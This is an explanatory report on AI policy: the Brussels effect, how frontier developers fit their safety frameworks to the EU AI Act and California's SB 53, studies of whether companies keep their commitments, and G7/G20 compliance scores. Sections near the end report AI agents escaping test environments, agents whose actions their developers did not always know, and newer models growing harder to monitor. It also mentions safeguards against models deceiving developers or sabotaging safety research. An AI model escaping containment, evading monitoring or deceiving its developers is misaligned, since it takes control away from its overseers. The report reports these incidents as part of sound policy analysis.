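The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules to the rest of the world through market forces. Companies adopt a rule to sell in Europe, then find it easier to follow it everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term. Her paper *Exporting Standards* (2014) built on research into a similar "California effect" within the United States, where manufacturers applied California's strict rules to everything they made.

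Bradford gives five conditions for the effect:

- The jurisdiction has a large market. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU rule on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected them. Japanese and Korean carmakers sold many cars there and adapted.
- It has the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish companies that break them.
- It prefers strict rules, because a company that follows the strictest rule usually satisfies the laxer ones too.
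- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay in Europe when a product becomes more expensive, whereas investors can move their capital.
- The company's conduct is hard to divide between markets, for legal, technical or economic reasons.

A merger, for instance, is legally indivisible because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. In the interview *The European Union in a globalised world*, Bradford (2021) also said that some companies behave the same way everywhere to protect their reputation. They could divide their products but don't want customers elsewhere to think that Europeans get better protection.

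The EU AI Act satisfies most of these conditions, but the EU's capacity to enforce it is less certain. The European Commission's AI Office had 145 staff when the Commission's power to fine model providers began in August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). These included 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in the regulation and compliance team, and the Commission had asked for 38 more staff. Bradford also expected foreign governments to have little power to restrain the EU, but President Trump has threatened it with "a very big price" for fining Google under a different digital law.

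Sometimes no single jurisdiction has the strictest rules on every point. Bradford noted that a company that cannot vary its conduct by jurisdiction may then exceed what any one regulator requires. Incident reporting is a likely example, because the EU Code is stricter on disruption to infrastructure and New York will be stricter on the deaths it covers. A developer with one internal procedure for all its offices would have to use the shortest deadline for each kind of event. That procedure would be stricter than either standard, even if the company still filed separate reports.

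### Applying the theory to AI

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applied Bradford's theory to the AI Act while it was still a draft. In its account, a company first decides whether to stay in the EU and, if it stays, whether to sell the EU-compliant product elsewhere too.

By the time of the second decision, the company has already committed to the fixed cost of building a compliant product, so it compares only the profits each option would bring outside the EU. Selling the compliant product there may lose some customers and add costs that grow with the number of users, such as wages for people who oversee the system. These costs can be large. Facebook, for example, had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to one 2021 report. Selling a separate product avoids these costs, but the company must maintain, document and check two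 versions.

The cost of maintaining separate versions depends largely on how early in development they have to diverge, which Siegmann and Anderljung call forking. An early fork, such as training a second model on different data, is expensive, while a late fork can be very cheap. Tesla, for example, used a software update to reduce Autopilot's functions in the EU and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A company can also show only its European users a notice that they are talking to a chatbot.

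Siegmann and Anderljung made several predictions from this:

- Some developers of general-purpose models would probably apply EU requirements worldwide, especially if the final Act covered such models and compliance required an early fork.
- Duties such as risk management and record-keeping would spread more readily than notices to users, unless customers came to see the notices as a mark of quality.
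- The Act would have less effect on products in China, because the dominant Chinese technology companies mostly operated only at home, and those that sold abroad tended to have separate products already.

The final Act did cover general-purpose models. Since 2025, developers have had to choose how to comply with it alongside the new American laws.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary safety framework, in September 2023, before any of these laws applied. When it announced in July 2025 that it would sign the EU Code, Anthropic said the frameworks the Code requires build on the RSP. Anthropic could have turned the RSP into its legal document for both the EU and California.

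In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a second framework, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements". Its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) remained a voluntary policy that sets out what the company considers best practice, even where that differs from the law.

Each document covers some risks that the other doesn't. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The RSP sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research.

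SB 53 and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) also use "catastrophic risk" differently. SB 53 defines it by fixed thresholds for casualties and damage. A footnote in the policy reserves the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. In a single document, a developer would have to explain each time which meaning it intended.

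Anthropic says it made this separation so that the RSP could focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than on every legal obligation. The separation also limits Anthropic's legal exposure, because California can fine a large developer for breaking the promises in its SB 53 framework. The RSP contains public goals that Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and these would be awkward in a document that a state can enforce. A voluntary policy is also easier to revise, and Anthropic issued five versions of the RSP between February and July 2026.

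The law can still apply to the RSP in some cases, despite the separation. Kodama and Chen note that false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk could violate SB 53, and a developer could make such a statement in a voluntary policy too. But a promise that appears only in the RSP is probably harder for California to enforce than one in the compliance framework. Outsiders therefore need to check which document contains a promise before asking whether the company has kept it.

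Anthropic's compliance framework appears to combine American and European requirements. The company's December 2025 announcement did not list harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects, but its Transparency Hub does, and of the two standards only the EU Code covers that risk. Anthropic therefore seems to have chosen one document for several laws and a separate one for its voluntary policy.

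Anthropic uses the same practices to meet several of its voluntary pledges. Its Transparency Hub describes the company's practices on each subject and lists the related pledges. For instance, it lists the Hiroshima code, the Seoul commitments and the Seoul AI Business Pledge under the RSP and the compliance framework. Anthropic says that the core requirements of the voluntary frameworks overlap considerably, which means this approach takes little extra work.

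### OpenAI's combined document

OpenAI made a similar choice in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of a longer Safety and Security Framework that OpenAI keeps under the EU Code. The EU therefore receives a fuller document than the public does in either place.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI maintains its older voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, separately from the document it wrote for regulators. OpenAI calls the framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes internal practices beyond what the law currently requires.

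Combining the California and EU documents saves work but raises a legal question. The new framework covers harmful manipulation, as the EU Code requires. If OpenAI broke a promise about manipulation, California might argue that the company had failed to follow its own framework and owed a fine. OpenAI could reply that, by its own terms, the document is its California framework only where it concerns catastrophic risks as SB 53 defines them. This kind of legal risk is the deciding factor in the invented report example, but OpenAI presumably considered it small enough to accept.

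### xAI's partial signature

The EU Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is only for the few whose models pose systemic risk. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would sign only the safety and security chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

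xAI explained that it supported the promotion of AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported.

This choice did not exempt xAI from any part of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, xAI must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright obligations. For transparency, signatories can fill in a standard documentation form, while xAI has to provide the legally required information in another way and be ready to defend its method. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that policy need not follow the Code's copyright chapter.

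A partial signature makes sense for a company whose practice already resembles one chapter but not the others. xAI had to write down its safety procedures anyway for the Risk Management Framework it published in August 2025, but it openly opposed commitments in the copyright chapter.

### Meta's refusal to sign

Meta signed none of the three chapters. It cited legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land. It remains bound by the AI Act wherever it offers a covered model in the EU, but it cannot point to the Code as evidence that it complies. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the guidelines and legal text that Kodama and Chen quote set out what such a company must do instead:

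1. It works out which duties the Act itself imposes on its models, leaving aside the more detailed measures in the Code.
2. It reports to the AI Office the measures it has taken to meet those duties.
3. It explains why these measures are sufficient. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code.
4. The Commission assesses the explanation.
5. The company answers further questions for as long as the model is in use. The Commission warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models, including after they modify them.

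A company in Meta's position might use its own staff to test a new model, although the Code calls for independent outside evaluators. In its gap analysis, the company would identify this difference and argue that its internal team was independent and skilled enough to find the same dangers. The AI Office could accept the argument, ask for more evidence or request access to the model to run its own evaluation. If the Commission concluded that the company had broken the Act, it could order corrective measures or impose a fine.

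The Code therefore remains the main point of comparison even for companies that reject it. Meta has more freedom to choose its methods because it refused to sign, but it must justify each choice. Signatories get an easier process because the Commission concentrates on whether they follow the Code. The Commission also promised not to automatically treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they needed time after signing to implement everything. Signatories can withdraw at any time, and a company that refused in 2025 can still sign.

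Meta could base its explanation to the AI Office on its existing Frontier AI Framework, adding anything the Act requires that the framework lacks. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists version 1.1 of the framework, dated July 2025.

The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* reports that Meta signed the provider section of a different EU code in 2026, along with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That code covers the marking of AI-generated content. Meta's objection in 2025 was therefore to a particular code rather than to European codes in general.

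### Google and the Chinese developers

Google signed the whole Code of Practice but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences. A company can disagree with a rule and still find that signing the code is the easiest way to comply. Google also kept its own policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, and published version 3.0 in September 2025, less than two months after it agreed to sign.

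The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the Commission's list of signatories. The Future of Life Institute's comparison includes all three but lists no safety framework for them, although it does for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A Chinese company that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU has the same choice as Meta. The signatory list doesn't show whether any of the three has sent the AI Office an explanation.

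### How well the predictions have held up

The clearest example of a Brussels effect so far concerns the marking of AI-generated content, not catastrophic risk. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required providers to mark such content in a machine-readable form. Anthropic puts an invisible watermark in the text that its Claude models produce and attaches signed information about origin to image files. It is applying both worldwide, according to The Next Web.

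Siegmann and Anderljung had expected transparency duties to spread only weakly beyond Europe, since a company could apply them to European users alone. Their main example was a chatbot notice, which is easy to switch off outside Europe. A watermark is harder to confine, because customers can publish text in Europe that was generated in the United States. Siegmann and Anderljung also noted that the draft Act would cover providers outside the EU if people used their systems' output in the EU. This may explain Anthropic's decision, but so could simpler engineering or concern for its reputation.

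The evidence on safety frameworks is harder to interpret. Anthropic's compliance framework describes how the company assesses its frontier models in general, which is consistent with using the same practice worldwide. But Anthropic had a safety framework two years before the EU Code existed, and it says that SB 53 formalised practices that responsible laboratories already followed. If legislators wrote existing practice into law, the similarity doesn't show that the law changed anything. The inclusion of harmful manipulation is better evidence of European influence.

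The documents fit the cost comparison better than they fit a rule of following the strictest standard everywhere. Anthropic and OpenAI both combined legal requirements that overlapped heavily but kept their voluntary policies separate. The absence of Chinese signatories is only weak evidence for the prediction about China, because a company may apply EU rules without signing the Code, or sign the Code and apply it only in Europe.

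### Delaying or withholding products

Siegmann and Anderljung warned that developers might launch products elsewhere first and take on the cost of EU compliance later. In July 2024, Meta went further and said it would not release its forthcoming multimodal (image and text) Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Meta's main concern was whether data protection law would let it train models on Europeans' data, so the decision is poor evidence about the effect of AI safety rules.

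Meta refused the Code of Practice and xAI signed only part of it, but both have stayed in Europe. Meta signed the content-marking code in 2026, which suggests that it intends to keep offering AI products there, and xAI's partial signature committed it to European safety procedures. Both companies apparently considered the European market worth the burden of explaining themselves to the AI Office.

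A delay is harder to attribute to a particular rule than an outright refusal. A company may launch late in Europe because of privacy law, competition law, translation or a shortage of computing capacity, and if it is lobbying against regulation, it has an incentive to blame regulation for the delay. It can also release a product on time without some features, as Tesla did with Autopilot, and a study of launch dates alone would miss this.

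## Do developers carry out what they have promised?

Most large developers have published the safety documents they promised. Whether they follow those documents is much harder to establish, because the companies hold nearly all the evidence and no American or European regulator could demand it before 2026. Researchers have therefore had to rely mainly on what the companies say about themselves.

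### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies.

The commitments contained no test of success, so Wang and colleagues divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for instance, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. The researchers then looked for documents each company had issued by December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own documents showed it had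 met.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. They may have made more effort than the others, but large developers also publish more documents of every kind.

Companies scored especially low on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity practices for weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on all three. The other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) averaged a little over half.

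#### Why a zero does not prove a breach

Suppose three companies have promised to limit access to their model weights. The first lets only a few engineers access them and describes this policy on its website. The second has the same policy but keeps it private. The third lets hundreds of employees copy the weights and publishes nothing. Under this method, the first company earns a point and the other two get zero, although only the third has broken its promise.

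A company can have good reason not to describe its security in detail, since the description might help a thief. It may also have given a government information that it is not free to publish itself. Some documents are hard to find because companies remove old pages or keep them deep in their websites.

The method can also be too generous. A company earns a point for describing a practice, whether or not it follows that practice or changed anything because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it.

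The scope of the promises is another difficulty. The first seven companies made promises only about models more powerful than any then on the market, while the later signatories' promises covered models more powerful than their own best model. A company that never built such a model could argue that its promises never applied.

For most indicators, a zero means that the public cannot check whether the company kept its promise. Seven indicators are different because they come from the commitment on public reporting. A company that promised to publish its models' limitations and has not done so has probably broken that promise.

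### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what 12 companies promised in their safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion. For having a dedicated executive risk officer, for example, it gets Anthropic's 75%, while the median for the real companies is 0%. Its total score is 54%, three times the real companies' median total.

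| Part of risk management | Median of the 12 companies | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment of risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is largest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy audit committees and risk officers from other industries. Methods for analyzing the risks of frontier models are still under development, and even the combined best practices reach only 39% on risk analysis.

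Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. Their study also measures what companies promise, not what they do, so a developer would score well for an excellent document that it ignored, and careful engineering would not raise the score of a thin one.

The wording still affects compliance, because a company can't break a promise that is vague enough. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, so a company can keep its promise without ever pausing. All 12 companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and several measured their risk relative to that of competitors. Outsiders would have little basis for showing that such a company had broken its commitments.

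Newer pledges have the same weakness. In September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia and Google signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that commits their companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. It would be hard to write a yes-or-no indicator for that commitment.

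### The Seoul record

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. Outsiders can easily check whether it did. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* tracks the results for 20 companies, four more than the original 16 signatories.

| Position in December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Safety framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
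| Narrower document published | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework published | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

At least 10 of the 12 companies with frameworks met the deadline. xAI had only a draft by then and did not finish it until August 2025. IBM has summarized its existing governance practices but does not specifically address severe risks, and Samsung's framework concerns AI that runs on its devices.

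The six companies in the last row were ten months late in December 2025. Because they had promised to publish, a missing document is good evidence of a breach, unlike most of the zeros in the White House study. Some could reply that they do not train models dangerous enough to need a framework. That defense is weaker for Mistral, which has since made further safety promises in the Paris Call.

Sixty percent of the signatories kept their promise, if publishing any framework counts as keeping it. Cohere and Anthropic both qualify by this measure, although Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic's framework more than four times the score of Cohere's. The percentage would be much lower if only frameworks that specify when the company would hold back a model were counted.

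### The FLI index and the Hiroshima reports

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more of what companies do than a study of frameworks can. Stelling and colleagues describe it as having 33 indicators in six domains. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers got grades in the D range. An expert panel sets the grades, so they reflect the panel's view of good practice as well as the companies' promises. A company can get a D without breaking any commitment, especially if it has made few.

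Participation in the Hiroshima code's reporting system is even weaker evidence of compliance. In the first round in 2025, about 20 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, answered a questionnaire about their own practices. Filing a report shows that a company is willing to describe what it does, and it gives outsiders claims to check later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

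SB 53 has made large developers' safety frameworks enforceable in California since January 1, 2026. The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said one of the company's models was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level might help to automate serious cyberattacks. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developer or sabotaging safety research. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

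OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests or in its internal experts' judgment. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model.

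The two sides disagree first about the text. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, found the documents unambiguous. If he is right, OpenAI breached its framework by releasing the model, however autonomous the model was. SB 53 lets companies revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could have changed the sentence before the release, but it instead explained the sentence when it first had consequences.

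If OpenAI's reading is correct, the case depends on how autonomous the model is. OpenAI admits that it has no definitive way to measure autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project argued that these tests cannot settle the question, because an older and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. California would then have to decide whether a company keeps its promise when it makes a reasonable judgment on uncertain evidence, or only when that judgment turns out to be right.

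The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Ten months later, no fine, lawsuit or official finding over the release has become public, so the allegation remains unresolved.

### Missing risk levels for newer models

In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian article based on Fortune's reporting, says the new allegations concern the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote for regulators in May. The framework requires OpenAI to assess each new model for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. Each category gets a level from one to three, and the level determines the safeguards.

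The Midas Project found no such levels in the documents OpenAI published with the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical", the highest rating, for cyber risk. The company said it complies with the law and that the newer framework explains how its existing practices match what regulators require.

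This allegation has a gap like the one in the White House study, because OpenAI may have assigned the levels and kept them private. That would breach the framework only if OpenAI had also promised to publish them. OpenAI's defense is weakest on loss of control, because the Midas Project says that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment for it. Since OpenAI keeps two frameworks, an assessment under this older one could then leave out a category that the newer one requires.

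### Who checks compliance in California

Both allegations came from a private group reading public documents. The advocacy organization ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted something like this. It argued that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) reached a similar conclusion and described what the law obtains from companies as "disclosure of intent".

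The Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53. Only the attorney general can seek the penalties, and private parties have no right to sue over a breach of the law's disclosure rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Employees can still sue if they suffer retaliation for reporting risks.

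In September, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and he then served a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The department also said it was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law.

In the lawsuit that followed on November 16, Bonta alleges, among other things, that OpenAI's statements about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. If the court accepts the deception claim, a developer could be liable for a misleading safety promise, even one made only in a voluntary policy.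 OpenAI says that it has strengthened its safeguards since the intrusion and published detailed technical and independent reports.

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer was the lead writer. The guide calls the law a critical first step and describes it as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

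Checking whether developers keep their promises is the less developed part of this arrangement. The Carnegie paper recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation, ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. It also lists choices the state still faces, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed a safety framework must be. A regulator will struggle to show that a company's framework falls short if it hasn't settled how detailed the framework must be.

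### The EU's first information requests

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. Sources disagree about the date. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in their dealings with the Office, gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives August 29, which is too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on August 26 in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, which The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) places on the following weekend.

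The Office asked developers of advanced models how they protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor the models after release. It also wrote to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. Mondaq puts this second group at more than 30 companies, but Borak gives that figure for all the recipients together, so the second group may be somewhat smaller.

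Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a provider of a general-purpose model that ignores such a request or gives a misleading answer still risks a fine. Inadequate answers can also lead the Office to use its stronger powers, such as testing the model itself.

#### Training-data summaries

The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of a model's training data, using a template from the Commission. In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI (*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, 2026). They found and graded five from other developers. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and Swiss AI's Apertus, but Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

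The rule requires developers to publish a summary, so a missing summary for a covered model is a breach. The small teams that passed show that the task is feasible, although a company with much larger and less documented datasets would have more work to do. For the first year, the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring the rule.

#### Questions about escaped models

Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had answered the first safety requests and that the Office was still studying the replies in early November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on November 6 the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents but that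 the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

A company cannot report an escape that it has not noticed, so complete incident reporting would require good monitoring as well as honesty. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They argue that the strictest EU duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify things like computing use and test results.

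On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, although earlier press reports had mentioned investigations. The Act exempts research, but Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

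### Do binding standards work better than voluntary ones?

No study has compared the two directly. The scores above come from different years and companies and measure different things, so comparing the average of 53% on the White House commitments with the median of 18% for safety frameworks does not show how well companies keep their promises.

Duties to publish a document give the fairest comparison between voluntary promises and law, because anyone can check whether the document exists. Of the 20 companies on METR's list, 12 had published the frameworks they promised in Seoul, though they faced no legal penalty for not doing so. Legal force alone evidently did not secure compliance with the EU's rule on training data, since seven months after it became law, Blankvoort and colleagues found no published document from three of the largest developers.

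Compliance tends to look better where a standard requires little change, and these two duties probably differ a good deal in how much change they require. Several companies already had safety frameworks before Seoul, so the promise required little change from them. A summary of training data may reveal material that a company would rather keep from competitors and copyright holders. The difference in compliance therefore doesn't show that voluntary promises work better.

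Voluntary commitments and laws differ most clearly after someone suspects a breach. Nobody can compel Mistral to publish the framework it promised in Seoul, or require the 11 companies that scored zero on weight security to show what they do. But the AI Office can demand documents from a provider and fine it for a false answer, and California can seek fines for breaches of SB 53. So far these powers have led to letters and replies, but no public fine under either law for the conduct described here.

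A tally of allegations would also be misleading. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study and has since drawn more public accusations under SB 53 than any other developer in these accounts. It releases many models and publishes detailed documents about them, which gives critics more promises to check. A company with a vaguer framework would be harder to accuse, even if its practices were worse.

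A better test would follow one duty at the same companies before and after it became binding. Safety frameworks would suit this test because OpenAI and Anthropic had them for more than two years before SB 53 took effect. Researchers would need to know how often each company followed its own procedures in both periods, and the companies have not published that. California will begin publishing annual reports on incidents and employees' warnings in 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The reports will show how many problems reached the state, but that number could rise because models misbehave more often or because companies report more faithfully.

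## How do states behave under several AI arrangements at once?

Governments make most of their AI promises at summits, and no one can fine them for breaking these promises. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto scores how well governments keep them, and politicians take an interest in the results. Chancellor Angela Merkel, for example, quoted Germany's overall score of 87% in 2015. The group's scores on AI are high, but they depend heavily on which promises it chooses and how it scores them.

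### The G7 scores

The group picks some priority commitments from each summit and gives every member one of three marks on each: +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for none. It averages the marks and converts the average to a percentage:

percentage = (average mark + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

If every member complied only partially, the G7 would therefore score 50%.

Kirton (2025) reports in *G7 AI Governance* that G7 members have averaged 92% compliance with their AI commitments since 2018, compared with 78% across all subjects and all summits. Kirton concludes that what the leaders promise, "their governments then do back home", and also argues that global AI governance depends on the G7.

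The 92% is an average of only four scores. G7 leaders made 32 AI commitments across the four summits, and the group assessed one from each summit.

| Summit | Commitment assessed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote workforce development and retraining programs | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI" by sharing research and best practices | 100% |
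| Cornwall, 2021 | "aim to rally all partners" around an open and human-centric approach to AI | 94% |
| Hiroshima, 2023 | One of six, which included advancing international discussions and taking stock of generative AI | 100% |

Almost any government could meet a commitment to "continue to explore ways" of doing something. The 2018 commitment called for actual programs and got the lowest score. This fits the argument that high compliance often reflects shallow promises, though four cases are too few to prove it. The 92% is weak evidence about AI safety because the three commitments from 2018, 2019 and 2021 did not call on any government to have dangerous models tested or to limit their release.

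A more recent assessment illustrates the marking. In Apulia in 2024, the leaders promised to try to make AI a source of inclusion and equal opportunity for workers. Rudolph and MacKellar (2025), in *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report*, set out what each mark required:

- A member earned +1 with at least four strong actions, such as a retraining program or AI courses for people in remote areas.
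- It earned 0 with one to three strong actions, or with several weak ones, such as attending a meeting on AI and work.
- It earned −1 with no strong actions and fewer than four weak ones, or if it acted against the promise.

France scored 0, and the other six countries and the EU each scored +1, for an average of 0.88, or 94%. Including this score with the other four would raise the AI average only to 93%.

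These marks measure what governments did between June 2024 and May 2025, not whether AI made work fairer. They also don't show why governments acted, so a government that launched four retraining programs for purely domestic reasons would still get full marks.

Compliance was lower in a larger sample. Nancy Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, reported in 2026 that compliance with the G7's digital commitments averaged 74% over 22 assessments, slightly below the average for all subjects. The United Kingdom led with 90%, the United States, France and Germany each had 76%, and Italy came last with 51%. So the G7 may not be unusually reliable on AI, and the Research Group may simply have assessed a few easy promises.

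### The G20 score

In New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (Raina and Batra, 2024) gave +1 to all 20 members assessed, including China, Russia and the United States. A member that cooperated on AI but did nothing to further discussions on governing it would have scored 0, and one that did neither for a year would have scored −1. The scoring rules define "promote" to include supporting or renewing old efforts, so a government did not have to start anything new.

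The items counted for Argentina, for example, include a seminar on web accessibility and AI, a regional conference, and a UN General Assembly resolution that passed by consensus. Argentina also joined a group of countries that support the G7's Hiroshima process and took part in adopting the text of the Council of Europe's AI convention.

Three of these five items come from other international arrangements. Where arrangements overlap, one act can count as compliance with several vague promises, and any UN member could claim credit for the same resolution. A government that attends many forums will tend to score well in each of them, even if it changes nothing at home.

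The G20 has asked for little more since. Kirton counted 195 commitments from its Johannesburg summit in November 2025, which the US government did not attend. Five were on AI, and Kirton called most of those unambitious.

### Broad texts and refusals

These scores cover only promises that a government has accepted. The United Kingdom has the best digital record in the G7, but it refused to join the main statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and no compliance score reflects that refusal.

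The United States refused as well. Kirton reports that 62 countries, the European Union and the African Union accepted the statement. It created no legal duties, so the two governments cannot have refused it to avoid legal obligations. They also did not reject international texts on AI in general, since four months later both agreed to a statement called "AI for Prosperity" at the G7 summit in Kananaskis.

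The G7 texts had also become easier for the United States to accept. At Charlevoix in 2018, 21 of the 24 AI commitments dealt with risks. At Kananaskis in 2025, only about one in six did, and the rest were mainly about the benefits and adoption of AI. President Trump agreed to both sets, so the American position on risk in 2018 does not predict the one in 2025. The United States did not join the Paris Call of November 2026, which asks for shutdown mechanisms and outside testing.

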